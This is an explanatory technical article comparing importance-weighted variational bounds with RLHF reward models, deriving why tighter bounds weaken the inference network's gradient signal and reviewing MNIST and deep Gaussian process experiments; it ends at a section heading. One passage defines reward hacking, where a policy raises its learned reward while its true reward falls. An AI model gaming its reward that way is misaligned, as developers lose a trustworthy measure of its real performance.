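# Why tighter variational bounds and more accurate reward models can both give a worse signal for optimisation

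## Two stand-in objectives and the gradients that optimise them

A stand-in objective is a computable quantity that people optimise because they cannot compute the one they care about. One example is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-probability that a model gives to the data. Researchers use it to train latent-variable models, which generate data such as images from hidden variables. Another example is the output of a reward model, a network fitted to human judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use reward models to train the language models behind chatbots.

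A tighter bound on the log-probability does not reliably train a better model, and neither does a reward model that ranks answers more accurately. *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) showed that tightening the bound can harm the training of one of the two networks that depend on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model far more slowly than a very inaccurate one. Both results are about gradients, the directions in which training moves a model's parameters.

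### A lower bound on the log-probability

A latent-variable model explains each data point $x$ with an unobserved variable $z$. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) gives a simple example for binary data such as black-and-white images. The model draws $z$ from a standard Gaussian, feeds it to a neural network that outputs a probability for each pixel, then draws the pixels from those probabilities. This generative network has parameters $\theta$. The joint density $p_\theta(x,z)$ is easy to compute for any given $x$ and $z$.

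Training should raise $\log p_\theta(x)$ for the images in the dataset, and that requires adding up every hidden value that could have produced the image:

$$p_\theta(x)=\int p_\theta(x,z)\,dz .$$

This integral has no closed form and no efficient estimator when it contains a neural network. Trying values of $z$ at random estimates it poorly, because nearly all of them would have produced some other image. The posterior $p_\theta(z|x)$, the distribution of hidden values given the image, would show which values to try. But by Bayes' rule the posterior equals $p_\theta(x,z)/p_\theta(x)$, whose denominator is the same integral.

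The usual way out is a second network. The inference network, with parameters $\phi$, takes in $x$ and outputs a distribution $q_\phi(z|x)$ that approximates the posterior, typically a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation the network computes. Since $\log p_\theta(x)$ does not involve $z$, averaging it over $q_\phi$ changes nothing. Writing $p_\theta(x)$ as $p_\theta(x,z)/p_\theta(z|x)$, then multiplying and dividing by $q_\phi$, splits it in two:

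$$\log p_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{q_\phi(z|x)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\big).$$

The first term is the ELBO, which one can estimate from samples of $z$. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so the ELBO cannot exceed the log-probability. The gap between them determines how tight the bound is, and it is exactly the error of the inference network.

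For example, let $z$ be 0 or 1, with $p(x,0)=0.03$ and $p(x,1)=0.01$. Then $p(x)=0.04$, its natural log is about −3.22, and the posterior probabilities of 0 and 1 are 75% and 25%. An inference network that assigns 50% to each value gives an ELBO of about −3.36. The difference of 0.14 is the KL divergence between the network's distribution and the posterior.

Raising the ELBO with respect to $\phi$ can only narrow its gap to $\log p_\theta(x)$, which does not depend on $\phi$. Rainforth and colleagues point out that when $\theta$ changes, the ELBO can rise because the model fits the data better or because its posterior has become easier to approximate, and that joint training can confound the two. This is a reason to want bounds that stay tight even when $q_\phi$ is crude. One is the importance-weighted bound, which averages $K$ ratios $p_\theta(x,z)/q_\phi(z|x)$ inside the logarithm. It equals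 the ELBO at $K=1$ and tightens as $K$ grows.

The inference network is useful beyond its role in training the generative model. In an auto-encoder, it is the encoder, which turns an image into a compact code. In some Bayesian applications, the generative model is fixed in advance and the inference network is the main product of training.

### A learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses a different problem, which is that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt. The team fitted a reward model to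 those pairs and trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

From here on $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an output. The reward model $r(x,y)$ is itself a language model, altered so that it returns one number. Its training usually rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption, under which the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference in reward:

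$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

A reward difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-reward response is preferred, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over pairs in which the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so preference data cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

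The language model in training is called the policy, $\pi$, a distribution over outputs for each prompt. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning began. (Many papers write $\beta$ for $\lambda$.) The penalty discourages the policy from wandering into outputs unlike those on which the reward model learned, where its rewards may be nonsense. In practice it can be very weak. The team behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) set $\lambda$ to 0.001. With a divergence that was typically below 100, the penalty came to less than 0.1, and the team thought it might be wholly unnecessary. RLHF is now one stage among several in the training of a chatbot.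 Where a program can check answers, as in mathematics, Lambert reports that many developers have turned the penalty off.

Developers want to maximise the ground truth reward, the unknown function that the reward model approximates. Unlike the ELBO, which never exceeds its target however bad the inference network is, a reward model can overestimate or underestimate the ground truth reward. A policy can therefore score higher under the reward model while its ground truth reward falls, which is known as reward hacking.

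### Two ways to estimate a gradient

As Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues emphasise in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), both objectives are averages of some function $f$ over samples from a distribution whose parameters $\psi$ are to be learned. These parameters could be the inference network's $\phi$ or the weights of a policy. Stochastic gradient ascent estimates the gradient of the average from a few samples, moves $\psi$ a small step along the estimate, and repeats. Because changing $\psi$ changes the distribution of the samples, differentiating $f$ at the samples already drawn is not enough to estimate this gradient.

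The reparameterised gradient avoids this by drawing $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and setting $z=\mu+s\epsilon$, rather than drawing $z$ directly from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The noise then doesn't depend on the parameters, so the chain rule gives the gradient of $f(z)$ with respect to $\mu$ and $s$. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), which introduced the variational auto-encoder, used this estimator to train the inference network. The estimator requires $z$ to be differentiable in the parameters and $f$ to be differentiable in $z$.

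Text offers no such path, since a token is either one word-piece or another. RLHF therefore relies on the score-function gradient, also called REINFORCE or policy gradient. It uses the identity $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$ to turn the gradient of an average into an average of gradients:

$$\nabla_\psi\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\psi}[f(z)]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\psi}\big[f(z)\,\nabla_\psi\log p_\psi(z)\big].$$

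To use this estimator, we draw outputs and increase the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. ("Score function" is the statisticians' name for $\nabla_\psi\log p_\psi$ and has nothing to do with the reward.) The estimator needs only the value of $f$, so $f$ can be a black box.

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that they equal the true gradient on average, but their variances can differ greatly. Suppose $f(z)=z^2$ and $z$ is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The true gradient with respect to the mean is 2. From a single sample, the reparameterised estimate has a standard deviation of 2, and the score-function estimate has one of about 5.5. Adding 100 to $f$ changes neither the true gradient nor the reparameterised estimate, but it raises the standard deviation of the score-function estimate to about 104. The score-function estimate multiplies $f(z)$ by $z-1$,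 so the constant adds $100(z-1)$ to each estimate, a term that is usually large and cancels only on average.

Subtracting a number $b$, called a baseline, from $f$ before the multiplication can reduce this scatter. Because $\nabla_\psi\log p_\psi$ averages to zero, subtracting a constant does not change the expected gradient. In the example, subtracting the mean of $f$ reduces the standard deviation from 104 to about 4.2. Baselines are especially important for reward models, whose zero point is arbitrary. A common baseline is the average reward of $G$ outputs sampled for the same prompt, as in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). Including the output under evaluation in that average multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$. Averaging over the other $G-1$ outputs avoids this.

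Subtracting the baseline leaves only the differences in reward between outputs. Mohamed and colleagues write the score-function gradient as a covariance between $f$ and $\nabla_\psi\log p_\psi$, so the gradient must be small if $f$ barely varies across the samples.

### Three ways a training signal can be poor

The true gradient of an objective is the expected gradient, and sampled estimates scatter around it. The scatter is the noise, measured by a standard deviation. Rainforth and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of an estimate $\Delta$, separately for each parameter, as

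$$\mathrm{SNR}=\left|\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}{\mathrm{sd}[\Delta]}\right| .$$

Averaging $M$ independent estimates leaves the numerator alone and divides the denominator by $\sqrt{M}$, so the SNR grows by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$.

A flat landscape is a region where the expected gradient is close to zero even though the optimum is far away, which makes it a bad place to start optimising. Ackermann and colleagues use "flat" in a nearly opposite sense when they recommend flat optima. They mean broad maxima, where small changes to the policy's parameters reduce reward only slightly, and they argue that reward models tend to be more accurate there than at sharp maxima.

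We can use these terms to distinguish three faults in a training signal. Suppose a model has one parameter, and the quantity that matters improves as the parameter increases. Each step adds 0.1 times the gradient estimate to the parameter, the noise is Gaussian, and the expected gradient is constant.

| Signal | Expected gradient | Standard deviation | SNR | Chance that a step goes the right way | Movement after 100 steps |
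| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 5 ± 1 |
| Points the wrong way | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | −5 ± 1 |
| Too small | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Swamped by noise | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 52% | 0.05 ± 0.1 |

The first three rows have the same SNR, so SNR alone does not distinguish a good signal from one that consistently leads away from the goal. Correcting a wrong direction requires changing the stand-in objective, because more samples only estimate the wrong gradient more precisely.

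A signal that is only too small is the easiest to fix in this toy setting, because multiplying the step size by 100 makes the third row match the first. This is harder with real objectives because the gradient changes during optimisation, and a step size that works in a flat region may be far too large at its edge.

The same multiplication does not help in the last row, where it gives a movement of 5 ± 10, because it scales the noise along with the signal. Matching the SNR of the sound signal would take 100 times as many samples per step. Yet the standard deviation in the last row is a tenth of that in the first, so anyone who chose the estimator with the lower variance would choose the wrong one. Rainforth and colleagues warn against this, because an estimator with a small mean needs a proportionally small spread. They add that a low SNR is always a problem, but that having a high SNR does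 not guarantee much.

People who design stand-in objectives have mostly tried to keep the gradient pointing in the right direction. For variational bounds, Rainforth and colleagues describe a common implicit assumption that tighter is better, at least if the gradient estimates do not become more variable. Evidence supported this assumption, since tighter bounds usually went with generative models that gave held-out data a higher probability. For reward models, the benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, the share of output pairs that the model ranks in the right order. Razin and colleagues grant that accuracy is a natural measure, because it bears on whether raising the proxy reward will also raise the ground truth reward. Both arguments concern the gradient's direction, so the expectation that a closer stand-in gives better training also relies on a tacit premise that the gradient's size and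 noise will be no worse.

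## How tightening the bound weakens the inference network's gradient

The premise about size and noise is false for the importance-weighted bound, the tighter alternative to the ELBO mentioned above, and the failure is simple enough to work out by hand. Rainforth and colleagues identified the problem in 2018, and most of the tests and refinements described below had appeared by 2022.

### Averaging inside the logarithm

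When the inference network proposes a value $z$ for a data point $x$, the importance weight of that value is

$$w=\frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{q_\phi(z|x)} .$$

The ELBO is the average of $\log w$ under $q_\phi$. The average of $w$ is exactly $p_\theta(x)$, because $q_\phi$ cancels in the integral. From here on, $Z$ stands for $p_\theta(x)$.

The ELBO is below $\log Z$ because the logarithm is concave. A weight of $0.5Z$ has a logarithm 0.69 below $\log Z$, but a weight of $1.5Z$ has a logarithm only 0.41 above it. The bound therefore gets looser as the weights scatter more widely around $Z$.

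An average of several weights scatters less than a single one. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, therefore proposed drawing $K$ values of $z$ independently and averaging their weights before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_K=\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K\sim q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\log\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\right]\le\log Z .$$

This is the importance-weighted bound. A variational auto-encoder (VAE) that uses it in place of the ELBO is an importance-weighted auto-encoder (IWAE).

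In the earlier example with two hidden values, $Z$ was 0.04 and the inference network assigned 50% to each value, so the two possible weights are 0.06 and 0.02. At $K=1$ the bound is the ELBO, which is 0.144 below $\log Z$. At $K=2$ the average weight is 0.06 a quarter of the time, 0.04 half the time and 0.02 a quarter of the time, so the gap shrinks to 0.072. At $K=10$ the gap is about 0.013.

Burda and colleagues proved that the bound never loosens as $K$ grows, and that it converges to $\log Z$ if the weights are bounded. The first part needs only the curvature of the logarithm again. An average of $K+1$ weights equals the average of the $K+1$ smaller averages that leave one weight out, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. As for speed, Domke and Sheldon (2018), in *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference*, showed that for large $K$ the gap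 is approximately

$$\log Z-\mathcal{L}_K\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}[w]}{2KZ^2},$$

which comes to $0.125/K$ in the example.

Nobody improved the inference network in this example. It still assigns 50% to each value, when the posterior probabilities are 75% and 25%. Extra samples did the work instead. Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud (2017), in *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders*, accordingly read the bound as an ordinary ELBO with a more complex proposal. To sample from that proposal, one draws $K$ values from $q_\phi$ and keeps one of them, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. With $K=2$ in the example, this procedure picks the first hidden value 62.5% of the time, which is already closer to 75%. (The match with the ordinary ELBO isn't exact. Domke and Sheldon showed that the importance-weighted bound lies below the ELBO of this proposal, by an amount they wrote down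 as a KL divergence.)

Burda and colleagues wanted the bound to tolerate a crude inference network. They thought a network with only 20% of its samples in the region of high posterior probability might still be good enough, which would leave the generative network freer to learn complicated posteriors. But if the bound barely depends on how good the inference network is, its gradient with respect to $\phi$ must be small.

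### The theorem and its derivation

A small gradient would do little harm if its noise shrank equally fast. To see whether it does, Rainforth and colleagues studied the reparameterised estimate

$$\Delta_{M,K}=\frac{\nabla\log\hat Z_1+\dots+\nabla\log\hat Z_M}{M},$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to $\theta$ or $\phi$. Each $\hat Z_m$ is the average of $K$ newly drawn importance weights, so the estimate uses $MK$ samples for each data point. Raising $M$ only averages more estimates of the same gradient. Raising $K$ changes the objective, and so changes the gradient too.

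Their theorem assumes that at $M=K=1$ the gradient estimates have finite means and finite, non-zero variances. It also assumes that the first four moments of $w$, $\nabla_\theta w$ and $\nabla_\phi w$ are finite, again with non-zero variances. Then, as $K$ grows,

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{M,K}(\theta)=O\big(\sqrt{MK}\big),\qquad \mathrm{SNR}_{M,K}(\phi)=O\big(\sqrt{M/K}\big).$$

So a larger $K$ helps the generative network but hurts the inference network. Going from $K=10$ to $K=100$ with $M$ fixed takes ten times the computation and gives a worse estimate of the inference network's gradient.

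The derivation takes a few lines. Any one of these averages, $\hat Z$, has mean $Z$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}[w]/K$. Expanding its logarithm around $Z$ gives

$$\log\hat Z=\log Z+\frac{\hat Z-Z}{Z}-\frac{(\hat Z-Z)^2}{2Z^2}+\dots$$

On average the linear term is zero and the quadratic term is $-\mathrm{Var}[w]/(2KZ^2)$, which is the gap that Domke and Sheldon found. The next step is to differentiate with respect to $\phi$. The inference network has no influence on $Z$, the probability that the generative model gives to the data, so $\log Z$ drops out:

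$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{M,K}(\phi)]=-\frac{\nabla_\phi\mathrm{Var}[w]}{2KZ^2}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{K^2}\right).$$

The expected gradient therefore shrinks as $1/K$.

The noise comes mainly from the linear term. Its gradient is an average of $K$ independent copies of $\nabla_\phi w/Z$. Each copy has mean zero, because the mean of $w$ is $Z$ whatever $\phi$ is, but individual copies can be large. Their average has a standard deviation that falls only as $1/\sqrt K$, and $M$ repetitions divide it by a further $\sqrt M$:

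$$\mathrm{sd}[\Delta_{M,K}(\phi)]\approx\frac{\mathrm{sd}[\nabla_\phi w]}{Z\sqrt{MK}} .$$

Dividing one by the other,

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{M,K}(\phi)\approx\sqrt{\frac{M}{K}}\;\frac{\big|\nabla_\phi\mathrm{Var}[w]\big|}{2Z\,\mathrm{sd}[\nabla_\phi w]} .$$

The linear term contributes nearly all the noise and none of the signal. The signal comes from the quadratic term, which vanishes faster.

The generative network's gradient doesn't weaken in this way, because $Z$ does depend on $\theta$. As $K$ grows, its expected gradient approaches $\nabla_\theta\log Z$, the gradient we want. This limit is nonzero unless $\theta$ is already optimal. The noise still falls as $1/\sqrt K$, so the SNR rises as $\sqrt{MK}$.

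Strictly, the $O$ notation means only that the SNR grows no faster, or falls no more slowly, than the stated rate. Daudel, Benton and colleagues (2022), in *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders*, proved that the rates are exact, assuming finite eighth moments, nonzero leading terms, and a condition that keeps the average weight away from zero. Daudel and Roueff (2024), in *Learning with Importance Weighted Variational Inference*, later obtained the result under much weaker conditions, mainly that $w$ and its gradient have finite variance and that the weights are not too concentrated near zero.

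### A better direction with a weaker signal

The formula for the expected gradient also shows an advantage of a large $K$. As $K$ grows, the expected gradient with respect to $\phi$ shrinks, but its direction approaches that of $-\nabla_\phi\mathrm{Var}[w]$. Following this direction would lead to the proposal whose weights vary least, which is the best proposal for estimating $Z$ by importance sampling. Rainforth and colleagues suggest that this is the right target, since the inference network is used to estimate $Z$ during training.

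At $K=1$, the ELBO's gradient instead reduces the KL divergence from $q_\phi$ to the posterior. This divergence is largest when the network proposes values that the posterior all but rules out, so reducing it favours proposals that are too narrow. Minimising the variance of the weights tends to make proposals too wide, because the variance comes mainly from a few huge weights, which occur where the posterior is substantial but $q_\phi$ rarely samples. Domke and Sheldon give the example of a posterior with more than one peak and proposals of fixed width. The better proposal sits near one peak at $K=1$ and in the middle for large $K$.

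A larger $K$ therefore gives the inference network a better direction to follow but makes that direction harder to detect. Rainforth and colleagues suggest that some intermediate $K$ may be best, but their theorem does not give its value.

### A worked example

A one-parameter example shows how quickly the signal disappears. Suppose the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the proposal is a Gaussian with mean $\phi$ and the same standard deviation, and $Z=1$. The best value of $\phi$ is 0, but the inference network currently has $\phi=0.5$.

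If we write $z=\phi+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, the log-weight is $-\phi\epsilon-\phi^2/2$ and its derivative with respect to $\phi$ is $-\phi-\epsilon$. At $K=1$ and $\phi=0.5$, the gradient estimate therefore has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, so it has the correct (negative) sign about 69% of the time.

For larger $K$, we need the two quantities in the theorem, which Daudel and Roueff give in closed form for this kind of model. The variance of the weights is $e^{\phi^2}-1$, and its derivative $2\phi e^{\phi^2}$ is about 1.28. The variance of $\nabla_\phi w$ is $e^{\phi^2}(1+\phi^2)$, or about 1.61. These give an expected gradient of about $-0.64/K$ and a standard deviation of about $1.27/\sqrt{MK}$. The table treats the estimates as Gaussian.

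| $K$ | $M$ | Samples | Expected gradient | Standard deviation | SNR | Chance of the right sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | −0.0064 | 0.127 | 0.05 | 52% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | −0.0064 | 0.0127 | 0.5 | 69% |

At $K=100$, a step is barely more likely than chance to go in the right direction, and it takes 10,000 samples to match the reliability of a single sample at $K=1$. This is the case in the earlier table where noise swamps the signal, even though the standard deviation is lower than at $K=1$. A larger step size does not help.

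The example leaves out the benefit of a better gradient direction because, with a single parameter and a posterior of the same shape as the proposal, the bound favours moving $\phi$ towards 0 for every $K$. Testing whether a better direction can make up for the noise requires a model with more parameters.

### The 20-dimensional test

Rainforth and colleagues built such a model, simple enough that they could calculate the optimum exactly. The hidden variable $z$ is a 20-dimensional Gaussian with unknown mean $\mu$ and unit variance, and $x$ equals $z$ plus unit Gaussian noise. The inference network proposes a Gaussian with mean $Ax+b$ and variance 2/3. The true posterior has variance 1/2, so the proposal can match its mean but not its variance. They generated 1,024 data points, moved every parameter away from its optimum by a random amount with standard deviation 0.01, and computed 10,000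 gradient estimates for each setting of $M$ and $K$.

For the inference network, the SNR rose as $\sqrt M$ and fell as $1/\sqrt K$. The theorem guarantees the $1/\sqrt K$ rate only for large $K$, but here it held down to $K=1$.

The generative network's SNR followed a less simple pattern, falling at first as $K$ grew and rising only later. In this model, the expected gradient for $\mu$ at $K=1$ is larger than its limit at large $K$ and points in the opposite direction. While $K$ is small, the estimate consists mostly of bias, which shrinks faster than the noise, so the falling SNR here did not mean the gradients were getting worse. The distance between the estimates and $\nabla_\mu\log Z$ fell steadily with $K$, while raising $M$ at $K=1$ made almost no difference to it because the bias did not change.

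The SNR treats each parameter separately, so the team also defined a directional SNR for the gradient as a whole. Let $u$ be the unit vector along the expected gradient. One splits each estimate into a part parallel to $u$ and a part perpendicular to it, and averages the ratio of their lengths:

$$\mathrm{DSNR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\Delta_\parallel\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_\perp\rVert}\right].$$

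The score is infinite for perfect estimates. Useless estimates still score above zero because even a random vector has some component along $u$, so the baseline for comparison is the score of a random vector. As $K$ grew, the score of the inference network's gradient fell to that baseline.

This measure still doesn't reward a large $K$ for its better direction, because $u$ itself changes with $K$. The team therefore repeated the measurement with $u$ fixed at the expected gradient for $K=1000$, which lowers the score of estimates at small $K$ for pointing in the wrong direction. Raising $K$ still hurt the inference network, so in this model the extra noise outweighed the better direction. Raising $M$ at $K=1$ helped until the bias prevented further improvement. For the generative network, raising $K$ helped throughout. The team notes that the measure doesn't settle which choice trains better,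 because a consistent error in direction may do more damage over many steps than noise, which partly cancels.

They also trained the model to see which parameters it reached. With Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps, $K=1$ and $M=1000$ gave the best results for both networks. This test favours the ELBO, though, because the best parameters in this model are the same for every $K$, however loose the bound is. In realistic models, a loose bound can pull the generative network towards simpler posteriors.

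### Where the theorem takes hold

The agreement at small $K$ depended on starting close to the optimum. When the team repeated the measurements with parameters much further away (a standard deviation of 0.5) and a wider proposal, the inference network's SNR fell only slowly with $K$.

The approximation behind the theorem holds only when the average weight is close to $Z$, so $K$ has to be large compared with the variance of $w/Z$. Daudel and colleagues showed that this variance can grow exponentially with the number of hidden dimensions. For the Gaussian test model at its optimum, it is $(16/15)^{d/2}-1$ in $d$ dimensions. This is only 0.9 for $d=20$, which is consistent with the good agreement at small $K$, but for $d=1000$ it is about $10^{14}$, far larger than any practical $K$.

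When $K$ is too small for the mismatch, one weight tends to be much larger than the rest. The average inside the logarithm is then roughly that weight divided by $K$, so its gradient is roughly that of a single sample. Daudel and Roueff found that, for Gaussian log-weights, the SNR returns to its value at $K=1$ if $\log K$ is small compared with the KL divergence between proposal and posterior and the log-weight is only weakly correlated with its own gradient. For the shifted Gaussians, now in 100 dimensions with a shift of 0.5 in each, the KL divergence is 12.5. Since $e^{12.5}$ is about 270,000, using 64 samples would barely change the SNR.

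In practice, the theorem's loss of signal therefore hinders the refinement of an inference network more than its early training. A network that starts out badly matched still gets a usable gradient, roughly that of the ELBO, and Daudel and Roueff expect it to improve as a result. The loss sets in later, when the match is good enough for the averaging to work.

### Three compromises, tried on handwritten digits

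Rainforth and colleagues proposed three ways of keeping some benefit of a tight bound without starving the inference network.

The multiply importance-weighted auto-encoder (MIWAE) splits a fixed budget of samples into $M$ groups of $K$ and averages the resulting bounds. With 64 samples, it might use 8 groups of 8, which gives a looser bound than a single group of 64 but a higher SNR for $\phi$.

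The combination importance-weighted auto-encoder (CIWAE) uses an objective that gives weight $\beta$ to the ELBO and $1-\beta$ to the importance-weighted bound. As $K$ grows, the importance-weighted bound's gradient for $\phi$ shrinks but the ELBO's does not, so the SNR for $\phi$ eventually grows as $\sqrt{MK}$.

The partially importance-weighted auto-encoder (PIWAE) trains the generative network on the tight bound and the inference network on the MIWAE objective. It can use the same importance weights for both objectives.

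The team compared these with the IWAE and the VAE on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using the architecture and training schedule of Burda and colleagues. Every method had 64 weights per data point. The table gives means and standard deviations over four runs, measured on test images. The bound at $K=64$ is the IWAE's own training objective. The team used the bound at $K=5000$ as a stand-in for the log-probability, which measures how good the generative network is. A smaller gap between the two bounds indicates that the inference network better suits its generative network.

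| Method | Bound at $K=64$ | Estimated log-probability | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IWAE ($M=1$, $K=64$) | −86.11 ± 0.10 | −84.52 ± 0.02 | 1.59 ± 0.10 |
| PIWAE ($M=4$, $K=16$ for $\phi$) | −85.68 ± 0.06 | −84.40 ± 0.17 | 1.27 ± 0.18 |
| PIWAE ($M=8$, $K=8$ for $\phi$) | −85.74 ± 0.07 | −84.46 ± 0.06 | 1.28 ± 0.09 |
| MIWAE ($M=4$, $K=16$) | −85.60 ± 0.07 | −84.56 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |
| MIWAE ($M=8$, $K=8$) | −85.69 ± 0.04 | −84.97 ± 0.10 | 0.72 ± 0.11 |
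| CIWAE ($\beta=0.05$) | −85.91 ± 0.11 | −84.57 ± 0.09 | 1.34 ± 0.14 |
| CIWAE ($\beta=0.5$) | −86.08 ± 0.08 | −85.24 ± 0.08 | 0.84 ± 0.11 |
| VAE ($M=64$, $K=1$) | −86.69 ± 0.08 | −86.21 ± 0.19 | 0.47 ± 0.20 |

The first column shows that every compromise beat the IWAE on the IWAE's own objective, although the margin for CIWAE with $\beta=0.5$ was well within the noise. The best, MIWAE with four groups of 16, scored half a unit higher than the IWAE. In this experiment, then, training on a looser bound gave a higher value of the tight bound than training on the tight bound itself.

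The log-probabilities are less encouraging. The VAE scored clearly worst, which confirms that a tight bound helps the generative network. MIWAE's score fell as $M$ rose from 4 to 8. PIWAE had the highest averages, and the team concluded that it could improve both networks at once, but the IWAE's score was not significantly below PIWAE's best. It is safer to conclude that PIWAE improved the inference network without visibly harming the generative one.

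The gap also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on both networks. The VAE has the smallest gap, but the team suspected that its generative model had simply learned posteriors that were easier to approximate. That explanation does not apply to PIWAE or MIWAE with four groups, whose generative networks were about as good as the IWAE's.

Two further measurements assessed the inference networks more directly. The effective sample size, $(\sum_k w_k)^2/\sum_k w_k^2$, is the number of equally weighted samples that a weighted set is worth. It was particularly low for the IWAE, also low for PIWAE, and much higher for the other methods. The SNR of randomly chosen inference-network parameters, measured during training, was also low for the IWAE. This connects the theorem to a real neural network, but it does not prove that the low SNR caused the whole difference in results.

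### A replication with mixed results

M'Charrak, Růžička and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in a report with the same title as the original paper. The ranking on the IWAE's own objective changed with network size. In a network of the original size, the IWAE had the best bound at $K=64$ (−84.64), followed by PIWAE (−84.72) and MIWAE (−84.98). In a network with more than twice as many parameters, MIWAE led with −83.47, and the IWAE and PIWAE were practically tied at −83.85 and −83.86. CIWAE with $\beta=0.5$ and the VAE trailed in both networks.

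These figures are weak evidence, because M'Charrak and colleagues had the resources for only one full run per method and their evaluation was noisy. The bound cannot decrease as $K$ increases, yet several of their estimated log-probabilities fall below the bound at $K=64$, by as much as 0.4 for the smaller VAE. Most of the differences between the IWAE, PIWAE and MIWAE are no larger than that. Enlarging the network also changed the results more than switching among those three methods did. Only the original four runs therefore support the half-unit gain on the IWAE objective, and it may not appear in every architecture.

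### The same loss in deep Gaussian processes

The theorem also applies outside auto-encoders. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which statisticians use to make predictions with error bars. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one such function into the next. One version gives each data point a hidden variable $z$ as an extra input, so that the model can predict skewed or many-peaked distributions. Researchers had trained this version with an importance-weighted bound.

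Rudner, Key and colleagues (2021), in *On Signal-to-Noise Ratio Issues in Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, asked whether the parameters $\phi$ of the distribution over $z$ suffer the same loss of SNR in these models. The derivation above relied on the average weight not depending on $\phi$. This is obvious in an auto-encoder but not in a deep Gaussian process, where $z$ passes through random functions that the model must approximate at the same time. They rewrote those functions in terms of fixed noise and showed that the dependence cancels, so the SNR for $\phi$ again scales as $\sqrt{M/K}$.

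In an auto-encoder, averaging over a batch of $B$ data points raises the gradient's SNR by a factor of $\sqrt B$, just as extra repetitions do. This $\sqrt B$ gain isn't guaranteed in a deep Gaussian process, because the data points share the same random functions and so their gradient estimates are correlated.

The team measured the SNR at $K=1$, 10, 100 and 1000 on several real datasets, using models of one to four layers. The SNR fell towards zero as $K$ grew, across datasets and depths. They then tested whether this affects predictions. Holding the bound fixed at $K=50$, they compared the ordinary gradient estimate with one that has the same average but whose SNR does not fall as $K$ grows. Because the objective was identical, any difference had to come from the noise.

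The less noisy estimate improved the average test log-likelihood from 0.59 to 0.63 on the "forest" dataset and from 2.33 to 2.57 on "solar". Both improvements were statistically significant over 20 random splits of the data. On four other datasets it made no significant difference. Rudner and colleagues had predicted this difference between datasets by comparing models that learn a distribution over $z$ with models that leave it at a standard Gaussian. Learning the distribution mattered for "forest" and "solar", where good predictions need non-Gaussian distributions. It made no difference for two wine-quality datasets, so a poor gradient for $\phi$ could not make their predictions worse.

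## Whether the bound or the gradient estimator is at fault

In the deep Gaussian process experiment, Rudner and colleagues reduced the noise in the gradient without changing the bound, and predictions improved on two datasets. This counts against reading the 2018 theorem as a case against tight bounds. The bound's gradient with respect to $\phi$ has to shrink as $K$ grows, but the noise need not shrink more slowly than the gradient. Tucker, Lawson and colleagues made this point in *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) and found an estimator whose noise shrinks faster than the gradient.

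### The removable score term

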